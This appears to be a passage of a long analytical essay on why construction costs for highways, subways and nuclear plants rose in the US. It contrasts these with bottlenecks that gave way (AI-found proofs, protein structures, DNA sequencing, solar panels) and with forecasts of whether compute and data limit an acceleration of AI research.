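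These percentages are correlations, and many things changed in America around 1970. States with higher incomes didn't spend more per mile before 1970 but did afterward, which is better evidence that citizen voice mattered. Income seems to have started affecting highway design once residents could influence it.

Michigan, for example, built one stretch of Interstate 696 near Detroit in the 1960s with little opposition. The next stretch would have divided a largely Jewish community, whose members fought it for decades, partly in court. Under the final compromise, the state hired a rabbi as a consultant, sank the whole stretch below ground level, and built noise walls, footpaths and three 700-foot plazas across the top. This stretch cost three times as much as the first.

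Some of this money bought things people wanted. If Michigan had to pay for harm to neighbors that it had once ignored, the second stretch may have been the better project. Comparing costs per mile treats both stretches as the same product, though the goal had in effect changed. A higher construction cost per mile also doesn't necessarily make travel more expensive. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe report in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* that the price of a new Interstate lane mile more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, while spending per mile *driven* fell by 10 percent.

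### Why a New York subway costs nine times as much

Citizen voice explains subway costs less fully, because democracies pay such different amounts to build subways. The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line would in a low-cost country such as Sweden, Italy or Turkey. Transit Costs Project (2023), a research group's final report on hundreds of rail projects, breaks the difference into five factors that multiply one another.

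| Source of the extra cost | Multiplies the cost by about |
|---|---|
| Stations that are too large or use expensive digging methods | 2.06 |
| Custom designs and equipment instead of standard ones | 1.35 |
| More labor, and slightly higher pay | 1.5 |
| Contracts that encourage high bids, disputes and delay | 1.85 |
| Outside designers, planners and managers | 1.2 |
| All five | 9 |

Most of these factors have little to do with technology. The excavation for one New York station was 2.6 times as long as the platform, while those in the comparison countries were 3 to 20 percent longer than their platforms. Labor makes up about half of construction costs in the American Northeast but 23 percent in Sweden, where wages are also high. The project's researchers attribute at most a quarter of the difference in labor costs to pay and the rest mainly to overstaffing.

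The contract factor is the hardest to check, because secrecy and distrust between an agency and its contractors raise every kind of cost at once. The researchers also worked backward from contracts in a handful of cities and warn that the factors are approximate. Still, the total is so large that most of it would remain even if each factor were off by a fairly large amount.

Because the cost factors multiply together, fixing only one still leaves costs high, which may be why reforms often disappoint. If New York had built stations of ordinary size and changed nothing else, the line would still have cost more than four times the low-cost baseline.

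High costs are spreading, too. School of Cities' *Understanding the Drivers of Transit Construction Costs in Canada* (2025) reports that Toronto's latest subway projects will cost seven times as much per kilometer, after inflation, as the city's first line did in 1954.

### Nuclear plants that got more expensive with practice

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American reactors and found a negative learning rate, with the cost of new capacity more than doubling each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. The four most commonly built standard designs showed the same pattern, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

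Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase for the same model of reactor. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators wanted more documentation and put inspectors on site. Builders had to redo finished work when requirements changed. Workers surveyed at six plants were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were crowded or crews got in each other's way.

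Safety rules explain only part of this. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, and attributed about 30 percent of its rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety oversight that interfered with the work. Research sometimes raised costs as well. The AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, is safer because it cools itself in an emergency without pumps, but its steel shell has to be five times as thick, which makes the building more expensive.

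Other countries had very different experiences. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, compares construction costs per kilowatt of capacity, leaving out interest.

| Country | Earlier plants (2010 dollars) | Later plants (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000 after 1979; $7,730 for the newest pair |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for most of those begun by the late 1970s | $2,200–5,700 for those begun from the 1980s to 2004 |
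| South Korea | $3,500 for one begun in 1972 | $1,690–2,061 for those begun from 1997 to 2013 |
| China | $5,180 for one begun in 1987 | About $1,300 for the most recent |

France falls between these extremes. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that French costs at least doubled. Pielke notes that they rose only modestly while the state utility repeated a design, and jumped when it moved to a larger and more complex one. South Korea kept to one standard design for years. China gradually replaced imported parts with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much, and its state-owned companies had cheap loans and a steady stream of orders.

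These countries also had lower wages, stronger central governments and less litigation, and the data can't neatly separate the causes. But the data are evidence against the theory that nuclear plants inevitably become more expensive as engineers add safety systems.

### One design in two countries

The AP1000 allows a closer comparison, because builders in Georgia and China worked from the same Westinghouse design at about the same time. Enki AI's *Southern Company Advanced Reactor Lessons, $36.8 B Vogtle Cost, 7-Year Delay*, a vendor's blog post, gives more than $30 billion for the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and about $10 billion for the first four in China. By these figures, each Vogtle reactor cost at least six times as much as each Chinese one. The totals are rough and may not cover the same things, and Chinese wages are much lower, so the difference in efficiency is probably smaller.

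When two places build the same reactor design at different costs, a lack of physics or reactor engineering can't explain the gap, so something else must be the bottleneck in the more expensive place. The same reasoning is more secure for subways, because the comparison includes Sweden, a rich country with high safety standards. For nuclear plants, Liu and colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation distort comparisons between countries, and Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independent checks of Chinese, Japanese and Korean costs are largely missing.

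The comparison does not show that the expensive country could easily copy the cheap one, or that the drawings contained all the useful knowledge. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* that China's first AP1000s took almost as long to build as the American ones. China then started a second series, whose builders have reached each construction milestone in about half the time. They evidently learned something from the first series that Westinghouse could not have taught them in advance.

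### Are institutions a form of knowledge?

A defender of the dissolvability argument can use the Chinese reactors as evidence. Knowing how to schedule crews, write contracts and inspect work is also knowledge under Deutsch's broad definition, so perhaps America's problem is a lack of *institutional* know-how, which AI could supply.

This reply is partly right. Georgia's second reactor cost less than the first, which suggests that American builders can also learn on the job. But they had lost much of their skill over 30 years when the country built almost no reactors, and they could recover it only by building. An AI that recorded every mistake at Vogtle and planned around it next time might help builders learn more from each project, but somebody would still have to order the next reactor.

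The subway case is harder to answer this way, because much of the missing know-how is already public. The Transit Costs Project, which has published its findings online, concludes that New York could bring its costs down to Italy's without large-scale changes in the law. But the people who would have to act on this advice often would not benefit from it, and some of them gain from the present arrangement.

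| Better practice | Who would have to adopt it | Who may gain from the present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, standard stations | The transit agency and other city departments | Departments that get extra space or repairs from the project |
| Smaller crews | The agency, contractors and unions | Workers whose jobs would disappear |
| More engineers on the agency's own staff | The agency and the politicians who fund it | Outside consultants |
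| Larger housing projects | Local councils | Neighbors who want less building nearby |
| One reactor design, built many times | Utilities and regulators | Companies with rival designs |

Construction of the Second Avenue line's first phase, excluding design and management, cost about $3.2 billion, of which labor was roughly half. Reducing labor to its share of construction costs in Sweden would have saved about $1 billion. The city could have offered 2,000 workers $250,000 each to accept smaller crews and still kept half of the saving. So a deal that leaves everyone better off seems possible in principle, but union leaders would have to trust the city, politicians would have to defend the payments, and contractors would have to pass on the savings.

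AI could help design such a deal, and perhaps find one that nobody has thought of. If we count that as knowledge, institutions are a form of knowledge. But then the forecast has to include the time it takes people to agree, and faster research doesn't obviously shorten that.

The timing of cost reductions can show whether ignorance or interests keep costs high. If ignorance does, costs should fall soon after an agency learns what others do, whereas if interests do, costs should fall only when something changes the incentives of the people in charge. In Boston, for example, the estimate for an extension of the Green Line reached about $3 billion in 2015, and the state threatened to cancel the project. A new team then cut the budget to about $2.3 billion, largely by replacing elaborate stations with simple ones. Simple stations were already a known option, but the threat of cancellation gave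 the people in charge a new reason to choose them.

Interests aren't always illegitimate, either. The residents near Interstate 696 understood the cheaper design perfectly well and didn't want it.

### What AI, robots and permitting reform would change

Each proposed remedy fits some of these explanations better than others. Robots address the amount of labor on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that automated construction, together with better management of materials, would cut the cost of a containment building by 34 percent from its 2017 level. The building would still cost 30 percent more than in 1976, because the newer design uses so much more steel and concrete. If robots did all the construction labor on a New York subway for free, the cost would fall by roughly half, but it would still be more than four times the cost of a subway built with human labor in a low-cost country.

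Small firms also limit how quickly robots spread. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 and saves $5,000 on each house. It pays for itself after 100 houses. Levitt built that many in about three days, but a firm that builds five houses a year would need 20 years. Renting could help, as it does with cranes, but moving and setting up the machine would reduce the saving on every small site.

AI that plans and coordinates work looks more promising, at least for large projects. Much of the wasted time at the six surveyed nuclear plants came from poor coordination. If better scheduling cut the wasted time from 75 to 50 percent of working hours, each worker would get twice as much done, without new machines or changes in the law. But the survey is more than forty years old, and workers spent some of that time waiting for inspectors, whom a contractor's software doesn't control.

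Officials have started to use AI on permits as well. In 2025 Los Angeles adopted software that checks building plans against local codes, to speed up rebuilding after its wildfires. The same year, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced plans to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that nuclear permits require. These tools can make applications faster to write and review, but they do much less to reduce applicants' fear of lawsuits from neighbors, or the cost of the plazas and noise walls built to settle them. In most years, land, planning and early engineering together made up less than 18 percent of Interstate spending, so eliminating the cost of paperwork would have saved little directly.

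Changes in the law address those fears more directly. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to federal agencies' environmental reviews, which makes it harder to stop a project in court. A month later California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its own environmental review law. If D'Amico and colleagues are right, projects should grow first, followed by firm size and investment in technology, and then productivity. A disappointing productivity figure for 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the reforms. California's exemption is also a limited test, because built-up areas have few sites big enough for a development on the scale of Levitt's.

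For reactors, the most important remedy may be to build the same design repeatedly. Spangler and colleagues project that the second American plant with two AP1000s would cost $10,000 per kilowatt, the third $7,800 and the fourth $6,200. MIT (2024) estimates $8,300 to $10,375 for the next two reactors at the Vogtle site. The Chinese schedules support the hope that repetition will help. American engineers also expected repetition to save money in the 1970s, but costs rose for all four of the designs they repeated most. The new projections assume that companies order plants without long gaps and deliberately carry lessons from one to the next. Spangler and colleagues name investors' reluctance to pay for the next plant as an immediate barrier.

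## Bottlenecks that gave way: mathematics, protein structures, sequencing and solar panels

Mathematics is the best case for the dissolvability argument because, between 2024 and 2026, AI turned the search for proofs from a scarce human skill into a process that sometimes takes days. A mathematician with an idea for a proof can try it the same afternoon, while an American utility that wants to build another reactor must first win over investors, regulators and often the neighbors. Protein structures, DNA sequencing and solar panels are older cases of a bottleneck that gave way.

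### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. Wang writes in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines* that perhaps only the timing was surprising, because students already train for olympiads by practicing, and machine learning suits skills that are learned through practice. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores within the contest's time limit.

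Then, early in 2026, AI began to solve research problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls the suspicion that nobody had seriously tried these problems, or that a similar solution was already in print. These explanations stopped working in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's well-known 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

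In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question of whether a smooth flow can break down had been open for roughly 90 years, and the proof shows that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 AI agents that worked on it.

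The agents needed 88 hours, but they started with useful information that this figure doesn't reflect. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it began after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. By then, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI heavily, and had made a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI also tried its system on every open Millennium problem, so the 88 hours covers only the one it solved.

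On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that five weeks earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said on a podcast that the problem was beyond current AI, and had guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

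As far as anyone can yet tell, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't require a new kind of mathematics, though many people had expected it to. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 of them, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of its links join steps in two different fields. Zador is not a mathematician and did the sorting automatically, so the numbers are rough. But they fit the view that the missing input was a search across more fields than any one person knows. If so, the 167 years without a proof were poor evidence that the problem would stay open, because they reflected the limits of human search.

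### Why proofs were easy to speed up

In *Math 2.0*, the slides of a public lecture, Tao (2026) explains the change. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one. Finding a proof requires no physical experiments or data from the world. Much of the earlier literature is available digitally, so AI models have plenty to train on. Tao adds that AI companies put mathematics ahead of other uses for these reasons, so some of the speed came from the money these features attracted.

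Mathematicians also don't need anyone's permission. The output of mathematics is knowledge, so a proof can be used without anything like a drug trial or a building permit, at least when the goal is only to know whether the theorem is true.

Checking a proof could once take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of it and could not check any further. Hales then led a team that spent more than a decade translating the proof into a form that a computer could check. In 2026, AI did the same kind of translation for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. The slow part of computer checking had been the human labor of writing out every step, and AI could now supply that labor in abundance.

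The Riemann proof passed its checks even faster, because Alpöge released it only in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proof had 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

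Reliable checking also lets people divide up the work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the results, confident that each piece is correct. Ten thousand AI agents would be much less useful if somebody had to check their work by reading all of it.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician at Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, several readers had reported problems they found with AI's help.

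A computer check covers only what is written in Lean. Torres also describes a paper arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its written proof. A mismatch wouldn't make the theorem false, but people reading the written proof would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

### What limits mathematics now

Tao points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even when people apply enormous amounts of computing to them. For many other problems, though, finding a proof is no longer the bottleneck, and mathematicians disagree about what the new bottleneck is.

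The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the bottleneck in mathematics is the choice of questions. In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he points out that more statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. With 50 symbols and 80 characters to a line, there are about 10<sup>136</sup> possible lines. If only one in a trillion trillion trillion makes sense, 10<sup>100</sup> remain. A machine that settled a million of them every second until the last stars burned out would get through fewer than 10<sup>30</sup>, and would probably never reach a question anyone cared about.

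People find good questions without listing the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do the same, partly because nobody has a good test. He ranks the opening of new fields higher still. One of his examples is geometry in more than three dimensions. Someone could have explained it to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of it.

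The results since August don't refute Ord, because people had already posed the problems. They had asked the question about prime numbers in 1859 and put Navier–Stokes on the prize list in 2000. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without the abilities Ord describes, and he takes mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. The line between proving and inventing may also be less sharp than Ord suggests, since an AI that has to invent a concept to finish a proof has done some of the work of opening a field. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments a strong researcher would recognize.

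Proofs were so easy to speed up because they can be checked quickly, but nobody can quickly check whether a question is good. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao says that AI has made generating ideas take almost no effort, so the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. The value of an idea depends partly on what others later do with it. When Copernicus put the Sun at the center, his model predicted the planets *less* accurately than the old one, until Kepler's work improved it decades later. An AI trained to prefer whatever fits the data best would have wrongly chosen the old model.

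Tao's main concern is human understanding. Solving problems used to be a good proxy for it, because people had to understand a problem deeply to solve it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people have "digested" them. The first is a readable proof about idealized fluids. The second is a version of the Navier–Stokes result with no outside force on the fluid, and its paper still needs work. The Riemann proof comes last.

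Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Within five days of the release, however, there was a version with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, though the draft relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. AI is evidently speeding up explanation too, but the last step, a person reading the explanation and thinking about it, is no faster than before.

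Whether this counts as a bottleneck depends on the goal. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it right away. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that this goal can't be separated from understanding for long, because people who lack understanding can't work out what to ask. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new, well-motivated explanations the academic credit that new proofs used to earn.

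*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes the view of Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions and developing understanding. The quoted passage gives no timeframe. The claim about understanding may be nearly true by definition if the understanding has to be human. The claim about questions is a forecast, and mathematicians' recent forecasts of what AI can't do have not lasted long.

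### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Until 2020, researchers usually had to find the shape by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, or by freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope. By a common estimate, each structure cost $100,000 and took months to years. Finding the order of the molecules in the chain, called its sequence, was far cheaper, so by 2020 biologists had roughly a thousand sequences for every known structure.

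AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests such predictions. Experimenters hold back structures they have just worked out, and entrants try to predict them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a prediction above about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best entrants scored about 40 in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Determining that many structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion, though nobody would have paid for most of them.

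AlphaFold could bypass the experiment only because of decades of earlier experiments. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited structures since 1971. The bank held about 170,000 structures by 2020, which at the same price per structure cost about $17 billion to produce. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, which it can do only because DNA sequencing had already become cheap. Someone might have had the idea in 1990, but the data did not exist. An AI company that hopes to repeat the success in another part of biology should first check whether a comparable data bank exists, because usually none does.

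Experimenters still deposit more than 14,000 structures a year, at least as many as before AlphaFold. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that even some predictions rated very high-confidence were wrong in places, so they advised biologists to treat a prediction as a hypothesis. AlphaFold 2 also predicts a single static structure, although proteins move. It was not designed to predict what a mutation will do or how tightly a drug will bind.

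Drug developers gained a better start on some projects, but a target's shape doesn't reveal whether attacking it will help patients.

### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centers spend to sequence a human genome.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average fall per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
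| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2015 | $1,200 | 37% |
| May 2022 | $525 | 12% |

Almost all of the unusually fast decline happened in four years, when the cost fell more than 900-fold. The centers had been using a method from the 1970s, with machines that by then could each read up to 96 fragments of DNA at a time. Around the start of 2008 they switched to machines that fix millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. Companies had sold the first such machines since 2005. A forecaster who asked in 2007 how much further the old method could improve would have got a sensible answer that didn't account for the new machines.

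In 2011, it was just as easy to make the opposite mistake and expect sequencing costs to keep falling as fast as they had over the previous four years. At that pace, a genome would have cost about $8 by 2015. The rapid fall came from a one-time change of method, after which ordinary improvement resumed.

The new sequencing machines also relied on the Human Genome Project, which had produced a finished human genome in 2003 after 13 years and about $3 billion. The machines read very short fragments, which are much easier to put in order when there is a finished genome to compare them with.

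The institute's figures cover only producing the sequence, and interpreting it soon became the harder part. In a pilot study for England's 100,000 Genomes Project, published in 2021, sequencing led to a diagnosis for about a quarter of the patients with rare diseases. For many of the others, doctors had the whole genome but did not know which of its millions of variants mattered. Cheap sequencing also helps with interpretation, because comparing more people makes harmful variants easier to spot, but the cost of interpreting a genome has not fallen nearly as fast as the cost of sequencing it.

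### Solar panels and the cost of putting them on a roof

Solar power allows a cleaner comparison because the part that moved and the part that lagged belong to the same product. In today's money, a solar panel cost about $100 per watt of capacity in 1976 and less than 50 cents by 2020. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) traced the decline from 1980 to 2012 to more efficient cells, cheaper materials and bigger factories. They credit about 60 percent of it to government policies that created a market, such as subsidies for buyers. So more knowledge was not enough without people who kept buying panels while they were still poor value.

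However, the price of an installed system, which is what a household buys, fell more slowly. These estimates from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory show the price per watt for a typical American home, adjusted for inflation.

| | 2010 | 2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | About $2.70 | $0.41 | 85% |
| Everything else | About $4.80 | $2.30 | About 50% |
| Whole system | $7.53 | $2.71 | 64% |

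"Everything else" includes some hardware, such as the inverter that converts the current for household use, but most of it is *soft costs*: labor, permits, inspections, finding customers, overhead and profit. By 2020, getting the panels for free would have cut the total bill by only 15 percent.

Klemun and co-authors (2023) distinguish soft costs from soft *technology*, the procedures and skills involved, such as how a city issues a permit or how a crew installs a panel. They found that soft technology had improved little since 1980 and that most of the fall in soft costs came from better hardware. For example, a six-kilowatt system needs about 40 square meters of panels if they convert 15 percent of sunlight into electricity, but only 30 if they convert 20 percent. The crew then carries and bolts down a quarter fewer panels, even if it works exactly as before.

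They attribute the difference to hardware being traded between countries. A factory in China that makes a better cell lowers the price in every country that imports it, but a faster permit office in Phoenix does nothing for Boston. The United States has roughly 18,000 local authorities with a say in permits and about 3,000 electric utilities, and an improvement has to spread through them one at a time. Since 2021, local governments have been able to get free software that instantly approves standard rooftop designs, but each has to decide to use it.

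Australia shows that soft costs can be much lower. Households there buy much the same panels, with simpler permits and less spending on sales, and pay roughly a third of the American price. Wages are high in Australia too, so cheap labor doesn't explain the difference. As with New York's subways, much of what America would need to do to lower its costs is already common practice elsewhere.

### What the four had in common

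| What moved | How people tell whether an attempt worked | What they could build on | Who else had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A computer checks every step | Digital literature and a shared library of Lean proofs | Nobody |
| Protein structures | Comparison with unpublished experiments | About 170,000 known structures | Nobody |
| Sequencing | Comparison with DNA of known sequence | A finished human genome | Only laboratories buying machines |
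| Solar panels | A meter measures the power | Decades of work on silicon chips | Buyers, and governments that paid subsidies |

In all four cases, people could find out quickly and cheaply whether an attempt had worked, and they rarely disputed the answer. This is what Nelson's account of uneven progress would predict. A success in one place could also be used nearly everywhere, without persuading each town or retraining each user. All four drew on earlier work that others had funded.

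Some of these bottlenecks gave way even though they required physical work. Sequencing needed new machines, and solar panels needed some of the largest factories in the world. Physical work seems to have affected how quickly these bottlenecks gave way more than whether they did. AI went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in a little over two years, while solar panels took four decades to become cheap.

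These four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often their shared features lead to success. But one success without a feature is enough to show that the feature isn't necessary, and treatment for childhood leukemia improved without a quick check. Doctors had to try each change in treatment on sick children, with their parents' consent, and then wait years to see who survived. Even so, the share of children with the most common form who lived five years rose from fewer than one in ten in the early 1960s to about nine in ten now.

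Most of the drugs responsible were available by the early 1970s. Doctors learned how to combine them, in what doses and for how long, through successive large trials, and hospitals cooperated so closely that most American children with the disease took part. Progress was steady but took half a century, which is enough time for ten rounds of trials if each round lasts about five years.

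## AI research itself: compute, data and human judgement

Someone who changes how an AI model learns often gets a first result within hours and needs no patient's consent, whereas doctors who changed a leukemia treatment had to wait years to learn whether it worked. If AI did this research as well as people do, each improvement would help produce the next. How much this would speed up progress depends on what else the research needs: *compute* (computing power) for experiments, data for training, and judgment about what to try.

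### Why AI research might follow mathematics

In the November 2026 essay that treats mathematics as a preview, Patel argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He thinks the ability to ask profound questions, which AI has yet to demonstrate, matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so settling many conjectures gives them only part of what they want, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody knows why.

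Patel adds that much progress in AI has come from persistently trying ideas from neighboring fields, something AI now does well in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. That may be true, but it is much easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them.

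Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define the score that AI is supposed to improve. In her view, turning a vague aim into a score that models can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good scores already exist. The main one is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Other scores could measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that good learning methods tend to work on many kinds of problems. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

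This dispute is about predictive validity, as in drug development. A score can be quick and exact and still rank ideas in the wrong order. A change that lowers the loss of a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a model with a lower loss may not be better at the work people want from it. AI researchers are far better off than drug developers, because they can test an idea on the real target by training a large model. But that test is expensive, and they have no equivalent of a mathematician's proof checker, which costs little to run and tests exactly the right thing.

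Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. The comparison used public datasets, so it doesn't measure how much companies depend on the outside experts they pay to help with later stages of training.

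### Erdil's and Kokotajlo's odds

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, discussed the same prospect with Patel later that month. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagree mainly about the chance that an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

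Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects faster research to remove weaknesses such as AI needing far more examples than people do. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. He also thinks the evidence so far is too weak for high confidence.

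The disagreement is mostly about two inputs, compute and data. People call an acceleration that needs no extra chips a *software* intelligence explosion, and most of the quantitative work is about whether one is possible.

### How a fixed stock of chips limits the speed-up

The research organization Forethought worked through the compute question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It used the economists' average, with θ setting how strongly the scarcer input limits the whole, and gave thinking and compute equal weight. If compute stays the same while the amount of thinking grows *L*-fold, research speeds up by a factor of

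((1 + *L*<sup>θ</sup>) / 2)<sup>1/θ</sup>.

When θ is negative, *L*<sup>θ</sup> shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, which leaves a ceiling of (1/2)<sup>1/θ</sup>. If θ is −0.2, the ceiling is (1/2)<sup>−5</sup> = 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast. The other columns of the table apply the same formula to smaller increases.

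| θ | 100 times more thinking | 10,000 times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At 32 times today's speed, a year's progress would take about 11 days. That pace would not last if compute stayed fixed, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder.

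The exact value of θ matters much more as the amount of thinking increases. With 100 times more thinking, a θ of −0.2 gives a sixfold speed-up, compared with tenfold if θ is zero. With 10,000 times more, the speed-ups are 15-fold and 100-fold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers, so the increase could be a thousandfold or more.

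Economists' estimates of θ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because the economists studied cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, and counted extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In one survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the very best. That guess is untested, but if it is roughly right, a θ of −0.4 is hard to believe, because it would limit progress with superhuman researchers to 5.7 times its current speed.

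Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute an experiment needs, they can run twice as many. In Forethought's view, perhaps the most important reason is that some ways of improving AI may not need compute-heavy experiments, and companies would turn to whichever were least limited by a compute shortage. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could have the same effect as increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

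### Does the formula fit the past?

The simplest form of the formula fits history badly. In the 13 years to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly 100 million times, while the labor devoted to frontier research grew a few thousand times. If the two inputs were in balance at the start and θ was −0.4, compute would now be so plentiful that another tenfold increase would speed up research by only about 2 percent. Companies would then have little reason to buy more chips for experiments, but they keep buying them, and their researchers keep asking for more.

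Defenders of the formula can reply that it should count experiments instead of chips. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, and those models have grown about as fast as the companies' total compute. A company with ten times the chips and models ten times as big can run no more *near-frontier* experiments, those close to the scale of its largest models, than before. The number of these experiments has therefore hardly changed, while the other input has grown perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort. With a θ of −0.4, both inputs would then still be worth paying for, as we observe.

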